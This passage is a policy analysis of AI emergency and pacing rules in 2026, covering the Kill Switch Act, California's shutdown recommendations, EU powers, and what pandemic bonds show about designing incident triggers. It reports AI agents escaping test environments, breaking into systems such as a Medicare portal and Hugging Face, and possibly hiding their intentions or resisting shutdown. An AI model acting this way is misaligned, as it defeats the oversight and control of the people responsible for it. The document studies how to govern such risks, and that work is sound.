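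On September 16, Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, tried to fast-track his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Senator Rand Paul blocked it. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyzes prescriptions. He proposed a committee to study the risks, but Kennedy refused because it would cause delay. The conservative site RedState's *Senate Bill to Stop an AI 'Terminator' Throttled* (2026) repeats Kennedy's remark to Fox News Digital that there was "no appetite" for regulation among Republican senators. Their leader, John Thune, saw no urgency and blamed Democrats for holding up a bill that a Senate committee had approved in 2024.

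Only eight weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the window to act before the November elections was "essentially shut". By September 29, bipartisan talks in the Senate had stalled, they reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). The same day, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House accord, which relies mostly on voluntary measures such as internal and external safety audits.

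| Date in 2026 | Response | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|
| July 23 | AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee |
| Week of July 20 | FRONTIER Act | Trahan is rewriting it; no new text |
| By September | California laws on independent AI verifiers and auditors | Enacted |
| September 15 | Stop Rogue AI Act, on standards for AI agents | Not enacted |
| September 16 | Attempt to fast-track the AI Emergency Button Act | Blocked |
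| September 24 | House bill of the same name | Not enacted |
| September 29 | White House accord | Signed, but voluntary |
| November 3 | Elections to Congress | Democrats control both houses from January |
| November 10 | American AI Security Act, on government review of models before release | In House committees |
| November 18 | California's recommendations | Need approval by the legislature |
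| November 19 | Outline of the SAFE AI Act | No bill text |

Congress had enacted none of these bills by early December. The exception was California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law that set up a framework for independent organizations that assess AI models and another that created a state registry of AI auditors. Legislators had introduced both in early 2025, more than a year before the break-in, so they are good examples of prepared proposals but weaker evidence that the crisis supplied the political will, because the legislature might have passed them anyway.

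California also provides the best sign that the incidents changed someone's mind. In September 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models. In November 2026 he went further than that bill. The recommendations in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) would let the state itself order emergency shutdowns and cap recursive self-improvement. His office cited dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped their test environments. The incidents were probably only part of the reason, because Newsom may run for president and attacking Trump's hands-off policy helps him.

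The recommendations are not yet binding. They need legislative approval, and California currently has no power to order emergency shutdowns of AI models, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Legislators can introduce bills from December 7, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Xavier Becerra, who succeeds Newsom in January, has promised to move quickly, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Advocates who are losing in Congress have taken the issue to a state, a pattern consistent with Baumgartner and Jones's work.

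The federal bills also drew on earlier work. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the FRONTIER Act grew out of a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan published on June 4, and that Hawley and Blumenthal proposed compulsory government testing of powerful models in 2025. Lieu and Moran could hardly have written all of the Kill Switch Act in the two days after the disclosure, and its text also suggests that some of it was written earlier. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and only systems that a company offers to others. The attack on Hugging Face began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. The bill might therefore not cover the incident that drew attention to it, which is roughly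 the kind of mistake Romano warns about.

Companies can prepare drafts too, and a company doesn't have to defeat regulation during a crisis if legislators take up its own version. In October, CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported on a proposal that would let the government block a model only when a very large harm was imminent, and would override some state laws. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

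Five months is too soon to call the window a failure. Congress took 17 months to pass the Oil Pollution Act, and at that speed it would pass an AI law in December 2027. The elections also changed the politics considerably. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports new Democratic majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Lieu will join the House leadership in January.

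Trump can still veto whatever Congress passes, and Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, recalls his promise to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so the Democrats would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Trahan is considering going ahead without Obernolte, her Republican co-author, who has not accepted her changes. One of them would preserve state laws that are stricter than the federal one, an issue that also held up oil spill law for years. Dropping Obernolte might produce a stronger bill that is less likely to survive a veto. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, have released an outline that also lets states go further (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release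 Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), but they have not yet published a bill.

### When a crisis does not help

A crisis may create political will for measures other than pacing. The July incident was a break-in, and the bills that followed mostly concern kill switches, testing and reporting. A kill switch can stop a model that is already misbehaving, but it does not slow the development of the next one. Among the responses in the table, only California's recommendations would allow officials to cap recursive self-improvement, the main concern behind pacing. Trahan's revision would require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement.

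Voters' anger was also largely about data centers. In an exit poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% said that AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question did not separate the two, but voters also approved more than 40 local and state measures restricting data centers. Six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permits and the cost of data centers to electricity customers. Many of those senators had shown little interest in voting on bills about rogue agents.

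Then in November an espionage scandal at Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, gave both parties a reason to tighten controls on chip exports to China. Lau and colleagues list four export bills whose text legislators were trying to add to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. All the conditions Kingdon describes were present, including bills already drafted. By December 4, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) presented the scandal as adding urgency to AI regulation in general. Export controls may help with pacing indirectly, by protecting the American lead, but they don't slow down any American company.

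Here a trigger has an advantage over a window. If a pacing rule with an incident trigger had been in force in July, the break-in would have led to a slowdown whatever legislators preferred to talk about. But the drafters would have had to define the incident well, and the Kill Switch Act suggests that this is easy to get wrong.

People may also disagree about what caused a crisis. In November, outages and attacks hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and CNN, which added to public anxiety about AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that investigators had found no link between them. If he is right, a law passed in response would have addressed the wrong cause. After the Hugging Face attack, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that by most accounts the system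 had done what it was directed to do. On that reading, the problem was a badly run OpenAI test and not AI as such. An incident trigger faces the same problem, because somebody has to rule on the cause before the limit applies. The simplest remedy is to give that decision to technical experts who are independent of the company involved, as an essay from the Cato Institute suggests for emergency powers.

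Thierer also warns of overreaction. Reason called the Kill Switch Act a possible knee-jerk response to a single incident, and RedState reported that Paul thought it "crazy" for the Senate to impose rules on a whole industry in a day. Cato adds that fear can make emergency powers seem normal before any emergency occurs. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governors used broad powers that old laws had given them, and limits came only afterwards. In 2021, for example, Pennsylvania's voters capped emergency declarations at 21 days unless the legislature extended them.

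Congress did not overreact to these incidents in 2026, when it passed nothing. But nobody died in them, and Congress might respond differently to one that killed hundreds of people, perhaps by banning whole kinds of AI work within a week. A moderate rule adopted beforehand would give legislators an alternative, which is a reason for AI companies to want one. It would also answer most of Cato's concern, since the essay recommends settling the rules before anyone is tempted to abuse them.

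Repeated small incidents may instead make people stop caring. Within a week of OpenAI's disclosure, the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) complained that most people were treating the break-in as a "giant oopsie" that required no new law. Birkland's definition requires a focusing event to be fairly rare, and by October unauthorized actions by AI agents were becoming routine. The companies' own responses may also have relieved some of the pressure. Kingdon's windows close when officials feel they have dealt with a problem, and the White House accord allowed the administration to say it had.

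Repeated incidents don't always dull attention, though. Three more notable tanker spills happened in US waters while Congress was working on the Oil Pollution Act, and they probably helped to keep the bill moving. Those spills left oil that people could see, whereas most AI incidents leave a log file and a company's statement, so dozens of them may have less political effect than one oil spill. Even so, officials in California treated the number of incidents as a reason to act, and the federal proposals of November came after months of incident disclosures.

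A trigger written into law would respond to the thirtieth incident just as it did to the first, even if the public had lost interest and no newspaper covered it. But a limit that took effect after an incident few people noticed would lack the public support that a crisis can generate, and companies could press legislators to suspend it just as they would press them to postpone a scheduled limit.

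## The objection that incident rules act only after harm

An incident trigger does nothing until something has gone wrong. That is acceptable in many industries. Aviation regulators learned much of what they know from crashes, and flying still became very safe. Critics of incident triggers think AI is different because some of the harms it might cause could not be undone. They argue that the first incident anyone notices may be one of those harms, and that if a smaller incident does come first, the response may be too slow to prevent the larger one.

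The objection can hold even if only part of this is true. If irreversible harms are possible, an incident rule fails to prevent them when no warning comes or when the response comes too late.

### Harms that heal, spread or last

Most AI incidents of 2026 caused recoverable harm. After an OpenAI agent got into the Australian Medicare portal, the authorities could close the gap and check which files it had opened. An incident rule suits this kind of harm because the first event does limited damage and shows people what to fix.

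Other harms spread. Malicious code, a stolen model or an engineered virus may be easy to stop in the first week but impossible by the tenth. For Ebola in West Africa in 2014, the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that an effective response would have cost $5 million in the first month, $71 million three months later and $490 million a month after that, according to Ritchie and Plant of the Center for Global Development, a think tank. The cost grew about a hundredfold in four months, or doubled roughly every 18 days. At that rate, a two-week delay raises the cost by about 70%.

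An incident rule cannot respond to human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI systems, because nobody would be able to apply it afterwards. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses that such an outcome requires several barriers to fail. An AI system's permissions may limit what it can do, its developer may never release it, somebody may contain the damage, and even after a widespread catastrophe enough people and institutions may survive to recover.

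It is hard to deny that AI could cause irreversible harm, and the disagreement is mostly about how likely that is. Someone who expects AI to cause mainly fraud and break-ins has little reason to accept the objection, since those harms can be repaired or spread slowly enough for a good response.

### Whether a warning comes first

The claim that the first visible incident may be irreversible is already false if taken literally, because companies disclosed dozens of incidents in 2026 and the world recovered from all of them. A better version of the claim is that some kinds of danger may give no warning of their own. For example, the attack on Hugging Face showed a lot about how well OpenAI contained its agents, but very little about whether a terrorist could use a model to design a pathogen.

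There is some reason to expect warnings from AI systems that act against people's wishes. The barriers that restrain them are unlikely to all fail for the first time on the same day, and if an agent breaks through its permissions but people contain it, they have seen an incident. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), calls such events warning shots and would like them to happen early, while there is still time to use the evidence.

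Carlsmith also expects warning shots to become rarer as AI systems become more capable, whether or not anyone has made them safer. A more capable system can judge when an escape attempt would be caught, so it can avoid the failed attempts that expose a clumsier one. A quiet year after a run of incidents could therefore mean that systems are safer or that they are better at hiding what they do, and a rule that loosened its limits after a quiet year would do so in either case.

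Some losses may involve no sudden event. People could hand decisions over to AI systems bit by bit until they could no longer take them back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats this gradual disempowerment separately because it need not include any single catastrophe.

### Whether the response comes in time

Legislators can allow for delay by setting an indicator trigger below the dangerous level, but nobody can choose how early an incident happens. In 2026 one government learned of a breach of its own systems after 84 days. Even a prompt response may not be enough because, as Carlsmith points out, the attention a warning shot brings doesn't guarantee a solution to a hard problem.

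Companies may also fail to slow down after a warning. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything. A catastrophe would harm both racers equally, whoever caused it, so the harm doesn't affect a racer's choice between leading and following. A warning shot that makes catastrophe look worse therefore changes neither racer's choice. If each believes its own system is safer, the warning speeds up the race, because each has more reason to keep the other from winning. Only something that changes the payoffs, such as liability for damage, slows the race.

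OpenAI's pauses don't fit this model well, since the company put itself at a competitive disadvantage by stopping, though only for weeks at a time. If the model is roughly right, it gives reason to doubt that warnings work by themselves. But a legal limit that an incident triggers automatically changes the payoffs, so the model also supports putting incident triggers in law.

### A comparison with invented numbers

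How much risk an incident rule removes depends on the chance of a warning. Let w be the chance that a visible lesser incident comes early enough for a response to help, e the share of the remaining risk that the response then removes, and s the share that a standing schedule removes without waiting for an incident. The incident rule removes w × e of the risk, so it removes more than the schedule when w × e is greater than s.

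Suppose, using invented numbers, that the response triggered by an incident removes 70% of the risk and the schedule removes 30%. If the chance of a timely warning is 0.6, the incident rule removes 42% of the risk on average, more than the schedule. If the chance is 0.3, it removes 21%, less than the schedule. The two are equal at a chance of about 0.43. If the schedule removed only 10% of the risk, they would be equal at about 0.14.

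Delay also postpones whatever good AI would do. A schedule causes this loss in every period, while an incident rule causes it only after firing. Suppose the comparison covers ten quarters and the schedule causes a loss of one unit per quarter. The incident response is stricter and causes a loss of two units per quarter, but it starts only if a timely incident occurs, at the end of the fourth quarter.

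| | Schedule | Incident rule, w = 0.6 | Incident rule, w = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of risk removed | 30% | 42% | 21% |
| Expected cost of delay | 10 units | 7.2 units | 3.6 units |

At 0.6 the incident rule is better on both risk and slowdown. At 0.3 the schedule removes nine more percentage points of risk but adds 6.4 more units of slowdown. That is worthwhile only if eliminating the whole risk would justify more than about 71 quarters, or 18 years, of the schedule's slowdown. It probably wouldn't for break-ins and fraud, but many people would accept a much longer slowdown if the risk included extinction. These calculations leave out incidents that trigger the rule needlessly or too late, which would make the incident rule perform worse.

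The least certain number is w, because nobody knows how often warning incidents precede catastrophes. It also depends partly on the rule, since a faster response or a broader definition of an incident makes more warnings count as timely. A World Bank scheme for epidemics shows how much a trigger's design can reduce w.

### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

After donors were slow to send money during the 2014 Ebola epidemic, the World Bank set up the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility to pay poor countries quickly in the next outbreak. A committee could spend a small cash fund at its discretion, and a larger insurance fund would pay only if an outbreak met conditions fixed in advance.

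To provide the insurance, the Bank sold $320 million of bonds in June 2017 and transferred another $105 million of risk through swaps, contracts with a similar effect. Investors earned 6.5 or 11.1 percentage points above a benchmark interest rate, depending on the class of bond. They would lose some or all of their money if an outbreak met the conditions, and get it back in July 2020 if none did. Japan and Germany funded the premiums. The World Bank (2017) presented the sale as a step away from "the cycle of panic and neglect", and supporters of incident triggers want the same for AI. Euromoney's *Saving the world, one bond at a time* reported the Bank's estimate that the facility could have raised about $100 million by July 2014, had it existed then.

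The conditions varied by disease, and all of them had to hold at once. For a coronavirus, according to the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020), at least 12 weeks had to have passed since the outbreak began. There had to be at least 250 cases, and 250 deaths in countries eligible to borrow from the Bank. More than 20% of the cases had to be confirmed. At least two countries had to have 20 or more deaths each. Cases in the eligible countries also had to be growing exponentially. AIR Worldwide, a risk-modeling company, checked the growth by comparing two consecutive weeks of WHO data.

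The 2018–2020 Ebola epidemic in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo was the insurance's first serious test. The insurance would pay $45 million at 250 confirmed deaths and another $45 million at 750, but only if the virus had also killed at least 20 people in a second country. Deaths in Congo passed the first level in December 2018, according to Artemis' *IBRD CAR 111-112*, a trade record of the bonds. By June 2019 they had reached almost 1,400. That month a family carried the virus into Uganda, where four people died, too few to trigger a payment. GlobalCapital later counted 2,169 deaths in Congo, but the insurance never paid for that epidemic. Meanwhile, the riskier bonds earned their investors more than $1 million a month, according to MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site.

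A World Bank official told Reuters reporter Karin Strohecker that the bonds covered cross-border events. Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan (2025), in *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response*, agree that the trigger worked as designed, and think critics should have argued about which events the insurance covered. But a payment made only after a virus has crossed a border and killed 20 people there can't help prevent the crossing. The discretionary cash fund did pay $50 million for this epidemic in 2019.

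COVID-19 was the only outbreak for which the insurance paid.

| Date | Event | Days since China informed WHO |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2019 | China informs WHO of the outbreak | 0 |
| February 27, 2020 | Iran reports 26 deaths, more than the 20 needed in a second country | 58 |
| March 24 | The 12-week wait ends | 84 |
| April 9 | AIR Worldwide finds the growth condition unmet | 100 |
| April 17 | The Bank learns that the growth condition was met as of March 31 | 108 |
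| April 27 | The facility's committee divides the money among 64 countries | 118 |
| September 30 | All the money has been transferred | 274 |

By the time AIR Worldwide's first calculation failed, COVID-19 had killed more than 100,000 people, the Gulf Times reported. Artemis suspected that falling case numbers in China, one of the eligible countries, had lowered the growth rate.

The payout was $195.84 million, the most the insurance could pay for a coronavirus. Holders of the riskier class lost everything, and holders of the safer class lost a sixth. Each country got between $1 million and $15 million. The payout exceeded the $107.2 million that donors had paid in premiums. But Ritchie and Plant note that the World Bank had already committed about $10 billion of new money from other sources, roughly 50 times the payout. *The devil's in the detail* (Tacheva, Brown and colleagues, 2025) quotes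 Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, as saying of the scheme, "It waits for people to die." The Bank let the insurance lapse in July 2020.

### Faults of the bonds and faults of triggers

Of the 108 days before the Bank knew the insurance would pay, 84 came from the 12-week wait that the designers had chosen. This was a fixed waiting period inside an incident trigger, and it did not depend on how deadly the outbreak was. The designers may have included it because early case counts are unreliable. The failed calculation of April 9 added only eight days.

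Requiring every condition at once was also a choice. Conor Meenan, in *The future of pandemic financing*, blames the growth condition for much of the delay and complexity, and thinks the trigger might easily not have fired if reported cases had followed a slightly different path. Each extra condition makes a payout rarer and the insurance cheaper. Madhav and colleagues describe a conflict between recipients, who want money early, and investors, who want proof. AI companies bargaining over a pacing law would be in the investors' position, and each condition they added would make the law more likely to miss a real incident.

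Other triggers have worked much faster. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, a Caribbean insurance facility announced a payout within hours, because its trigger was mainly the earthquake's magnitude, which instruments measure at once. The World Bank's later Pandemic Fund also avoids counting deaths. A WHO emergency declaration is the main trigger for its board to consider paying, though payment is not automatic (Pandemic Fund, 2025).

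In 2026 a different Ebola virus broke out in Congo and spread to Uganda. WHO received the first alert on May 5, according to PAHO's *Ebola Disease due to Bundibugyo virus* (2026), and declared an emergency on May 17. The Pandemic Fund's *Statement from the Voting Members of the Governing Board* (2026) announced on May 29 that the board had approved up to $220.6 million, 24 days after the alert, compared with 118 days for COVID-19. The fund also offered money to neighboring countries that were only at risk. The comparison slightly favors the newer fund, because the 24 days run only to approval, not delivery, and $175.7 million of the total was already assigned to existing projects.

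Better design would not fix every problem with triggers. Somebody still has to notice the event, and by the time WHO heard of the 2026 outbreak, people had already died, including health workers. People who draft triggers also tend to prepare for the last disaster. The 2014 Ebola epidemic had spread to several countries, and a later one that stayed almost entirely inside Congo did not trigger the bonds. An early trigger has to rely on poor data and produces more false alarms, while a late one misses the period when the response would be cheapest. In this respect, AI incidents look more like epidemics than earthquakes, because their size can stay unclear for weeks. Much of the evidence also comes from the company responsible.

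The same reasoning splits w, from the earlier comparison, into four steps. For a warning to be useful, an incident has to happen, somebody has to notice it, it has to meet the rule's definition, and the response has to start in time. If each step has an 80% chance, again an invented figure, w is 0.41 and the incident rule removes slightly less risk than the schedule. If the definition is broad enough never to exclude a real warning, w rises to 0.51 and the incident rule removes more. In Congo the incident happened and everybody saw it, but the definition excluded it.

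### How far the replies succeed

An incident trigger can apply before any harm occurs, although most existing law requires harm first. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) finds that the incident reporting rules in the EU's AI Act and SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, usually have this requirement. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The one clear exception is for a model that uses deception to get around its developer's controls.

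The paper proposes acting before harm when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and the damage. The theft of a highly capable model's weights would often qualify, because the developer sees the copy leave, the victims see an attack months later, and nobody can get the copy back. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) would go further and allow a halt to start on evidence that an AI system poses an acute risk of catastrophe. It also asks whether researchers could stage controlled scenarios that would serve as convincing warning shots, which would supply evidence without the harm.

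Near misses are easy to hide, so legislators could apply the slowdown only to those that meet the paper's three conditions and require only reporting for the rest. Incident rules would then not have to wait for harm, though something visible would still have to go wrong first.

A rule can also let one developer's incident slow every developer. Suppose each of four companies has a 20% chance of a visible early incident. If the rule binds only the company responsible, w is 0.2 for each. If an incident at any of the four binds them all, and the incidents are independent, w rises to 0.59, enough to beat the schedule in the earlier example. The companies use similar methods, so their incidents are probably not independent and the real gain would be smaller. A shared slowdown also gives companies less reason to hide incidents, since reporting one no longer gives rivals a lead. Careful companies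 will call it unfair to be slowed by a careless rival's incident, but that rival's model endangers them too. The rule still wouldn't bind Chinese companies.

This reply weakens the claim that warnings come too late, because the response no longer depends on each company having its own accident first. It also addresses the objection from the race model, since all the competitors' payoffs change together. There is still a delay before anyone notices an incident, and a slowdown may still end without anyone finding a solution.

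Defenders of incident triggers can also point out that a schedule may be too loose to prevent an incident. A 60-day wait on using a new model for research would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which began in a cybersecurity test. A cap on research compute allows more research as companies' compute grows. If compute grows by 180% a year, Larsen and Dean's sample company will return to its pre-cap level of capabilities research in about 17 months, although it will still be doing less than it would have without the cap. Legislators who had to tighten such a schedule after a disaster would also be acting after harm, and without a response ready. So the objection favors a schedule only if the schedule is strict enough from the start.

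None of these replies helps with a catastrophe that has no visible precursor. A capable model might hide its intentions until it could act on them, or a person might misuse a model that had never misbehaved. For these dangers w is close to zero, and even a weak schedule removes more risk than the best incident rule. Gradual disempowerment is the clearest case, because there may never be a day when a regulator could find that an incident had occurred.

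## Standby powers and responses promised in advance

A standby power is authority that a legislature grants in advance and that an official may use only after making a required finding. If that finding can rest on evidence of danger, the official does not have to wait for an incident, so the power could help with some dangers that an incident trigger misses. A pre-committed response instead obliges someone to act once a stated condition occurs, and leaves little to decide by then.

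Suppose a company's AI agents break into a hospital's computers. A standby power lets a minister order the company to stop training its next model, but doesn't require the order. With a pre-committed response, the company has to stop training whatever the minister thinks. A minister can leave a standby power unused because the company is popular, or use it to punish a company for its politics. A pre-committed response removes most of that discretion, but legislators can repeal it, and the company can try to evade it by arguing that the break-in doesn't meet the condition.

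American courts treat an agency's power to act differently from its duty to act. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. A court can order an agency to take a specific step if Congress has written that the agency "shall" take it, but the emergency bills of 2026 mostly use "may".

### What the proposed emergency powers would allow

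The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the secretary of homeland security issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The secretary would act through the director of CISA, the cybersecurity agency, and would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. A covered incident is one in which an AI system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down, hides an ability or action from its monitors, pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, or does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.

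Three of the four don't require harm, so the secretary could often act before anyone got hurt. But the incident must already have happened, so a test showing that a model could escape would not be enough.

The definition also excludes almost everything that happens inside a test, possibly including the attack on Hugging Face. Outside tests it is broad, because an agent that spends an afternoon reorganizing the wrong files is arguably pursuing a goal nobody intended. The main protection against a shutdown over something that minor is that any order must be proportionate to the incident.

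The secretary could order a company to stop running a model, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or shut the system down. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, warn affected users where possible and confirm that it had complied. CISA would then check, for instance by inspecting the site. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. That is almost 15 times the daily revenue from the system for a company just meeting the bill's threshold of $500 million a year. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, it is about 15% of daily revenue, which the company might choose to pay for a while. The secretary could also ask the attorney general to sue, which would be harder to treat as a cost of doing business.

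An order would have no expiry date. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the request would fail if the secretary did not answer within five days. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The order would stay in force while the secretary considered the request, which makes sense in an emergency, but a company wrongly shut down might wait a week for an answer from the department that made the mistake. Congress would receive a report but have no vote.

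The secretary also has to find out about the incident, and companies would have 15 days to report it. The attack on Hugging Face lasted three days, so a similar one could be over before the secretary learned of it.

When Senator Rand Paul blocked the AI Emergency Button Act, he raised the question of whether it would cover prescription software. The Kill Switch Act addresses that case by covering only systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, at current cloud prices. Because the threshold is a fixed sum, a company could use twice as much computing power before the law applied if cloud prices halved. The secretary would update the definition every year, which could correct this or widen the law's scope without a vote.

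The SAFE AI Act has less detail so far. Rep. Sara Jacobs's office announced "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", with civil penalties for violations. The announcement does not specify who would make that finding, how long an order could last or who would review it. Rep. Don Beyer, a sponsor, said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text, so those are good questions to send him.

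California's recommendations would let state officials halt a model on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that humans would lose control of it, according to UA.News. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. A developer could ask a court for a temporary injunction, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. After each order, the state's Office of Emergency Services would investigate and update its safety guidance. CalMatters describes the power as a fallback for when a company refuses to contain its own system.

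Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* describes two more provisions that matter for pacing. Companies would have to work with their cloud providers to prepare procedures for stopping training runs as well as for disabling agents and restricting access, whereas the Kill Switch Act lists only actions against a system that already exists. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they devote to automated research, and officials could restrict that research if it posed catastrophic risks. The power to restrict research would let the state limit the pace of development when it judged that necessary, without waiting for an incident.

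The European Commission already has a comparable power over sales. Since August 2, 2026, Article 93 of the AI Act has let it ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum is $1.5 billion, equal to 75 days of the Kill Switch Act's heaviest fine. But a company could comply by leaving the European market and continue training its next model in Texas.

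| | AI Kill Switch Act | California's recommendations | EU AI Act, Article 93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding needed | A covered incident has occurred | Compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or serious risk of losing control | The measure is necessary and appropriate |
| Who makes it | Secretary of homeland security, through CISA | State officials | European Commission |
| What they may order | Stop running the model, cut off users, shut it down | The least restrictive measure that works, up to a halt | Restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU |
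| How long | No limit | Until the imminent danger passes | No fixed limit |
| Who reviews it | The secretary, then a federal appeals court | State courts, while the order applies | EU courts |
| Status in early December 2026 | Bill in committee | Needs legislation | In force |

A government that lacks a suitable power may use whatever other powers it has. In June 2026, before any of the emergency bills in the table existed, the US government directed a halt to foreign use of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. In *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Hendrix (2026) took the episode as further evidence that companies and their users need a more stable system of regulation. The halt was also a poor substitute for a pacing power, because stopping foreign use does not directly slow the next model.

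### Limits on the official

The Cato Institute essay on emergency powers proposes limits on what governors could do in an AI emergency, most of which would also suit federal officials. Officials would need an objective trigger backed by verifiable findings, perhaps from a technical body independent of the company involved. Public anxiety would not be enough, nor would a company's own warning without outside scrutiny. A declaration would lapse unless the legislature approved it within a short period, such as 14 days. An approved declaration would last for a fixed time, and each renewal would need another vote and new evidence. Legislators would limit its scope by listing which emergency tools apply to AI and leaving out the most sweeping, such as seizing property or suspending unrelated laws.

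Cato's warning comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, when Michigan's governor relied on a 1945 law that allowed indefinite extensions, until the state's supreme court struck it down. Federal history is a better argument for making emergencies lapse by default. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, but the president can renew it alone, so the deadline does little to limit the emergency. Presidents renewed the emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over the Iranian hostage crisis in 1979 for more than 40 years. Congress originally kept the right to end an emergency by a vote of both houses, without the president's signature, but a Supreme Court decision in 1983 made such votes ineffective. When both houses voted to end Donald Trump's emergency at the Mexican border in 2019, he vetoed the resolution.

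As UA.News and CalMatters describe them, neither the Kill Switch Act nor California's recommendations would require legislators to approve an order. The Kill Switch Act is well scoped, since it lists a few actions against one company's system. Its trigger is partly objective, because a court can count 10 deaths, but people can argue for months about an agent's goal.

*Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, from Bureau of AI, a trade blog for risk managers, objects that California's "emergency" and the SAFE AI Act's "serious and immediate danger" are matters of judgment, and that nobody has specified what evidence would satisfy them. That is a fair criticism of a draft. But standby powers are valuable for dangers that nobody described in advance, which an objective trigger may miss. If legislators could describe every danger precisely, they could require a response to it and would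 not need an official's judgment.

It seems better to make short orders easier to issue than long ones, because most of the benefit of an emergency power comes from its speed and the harm from a mistaken order depends mostly on how long it lasts. An official could stop a company for a few days on strong suspicion. The official would need a finding from independent experts to extend the order, and a vote to extend it beyond 14 days.

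A 14-day limit also means that an emergency power can't do much pacing by itself. Stopping a training run for two weeks delays the next model by two weeks at most. The order would pause the work while legislators decided whether to impose a longer restriction. If they were deadlocked, as Congress was for most of 2026, a declaration that lapses by default would release the company whether or not it had fixed anything.

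Cato would not let officials rely on a company's unscrutinized warning, but often only the company has the evidence. For 30 days in 2026, nobody outside OpenAI could have told an Australian official that an agent had been inside the Medicare portal. An independent technical body can make findings quickly only if it has people or instruments inside the company before the emergency starts.

### Whether an order would work

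An official can have the power to intervene, correctly find that it should be used, and still fail to stop an AI system. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that no single off switch exists. A company can turn off individual servers, but powerful AI systems run across many computers, and researchers don't know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that under the Act, the developer would carry out the government's order, and Homeland Security would have no direct access to the developer's servers.

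The bill's supporters present the lack of a guaranteed shutdown ability as the reason to pass it. In a statement released by the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, one of them complained that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut one down. The bill would require them to maintain that ability, but not to rehearse using it. Without a rehearsal, it is hard to tell whether a company can shut a model down or only has a document saying it can. In September, OpenAI took far longer than its own 30-minute limit to stop a run from which an agent had escaped, even though it wanted to stop the run, as a company resisting a government order would not.

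Al Bayan reports that, under the recommendations of California's experts, independent technical bodies would regularly test the shutdown procedures and check that a model could not resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. The experts also concede that it is hard to disable a model already running on independent servers. An order to the developer does not affect copies made from published or stolen weights.

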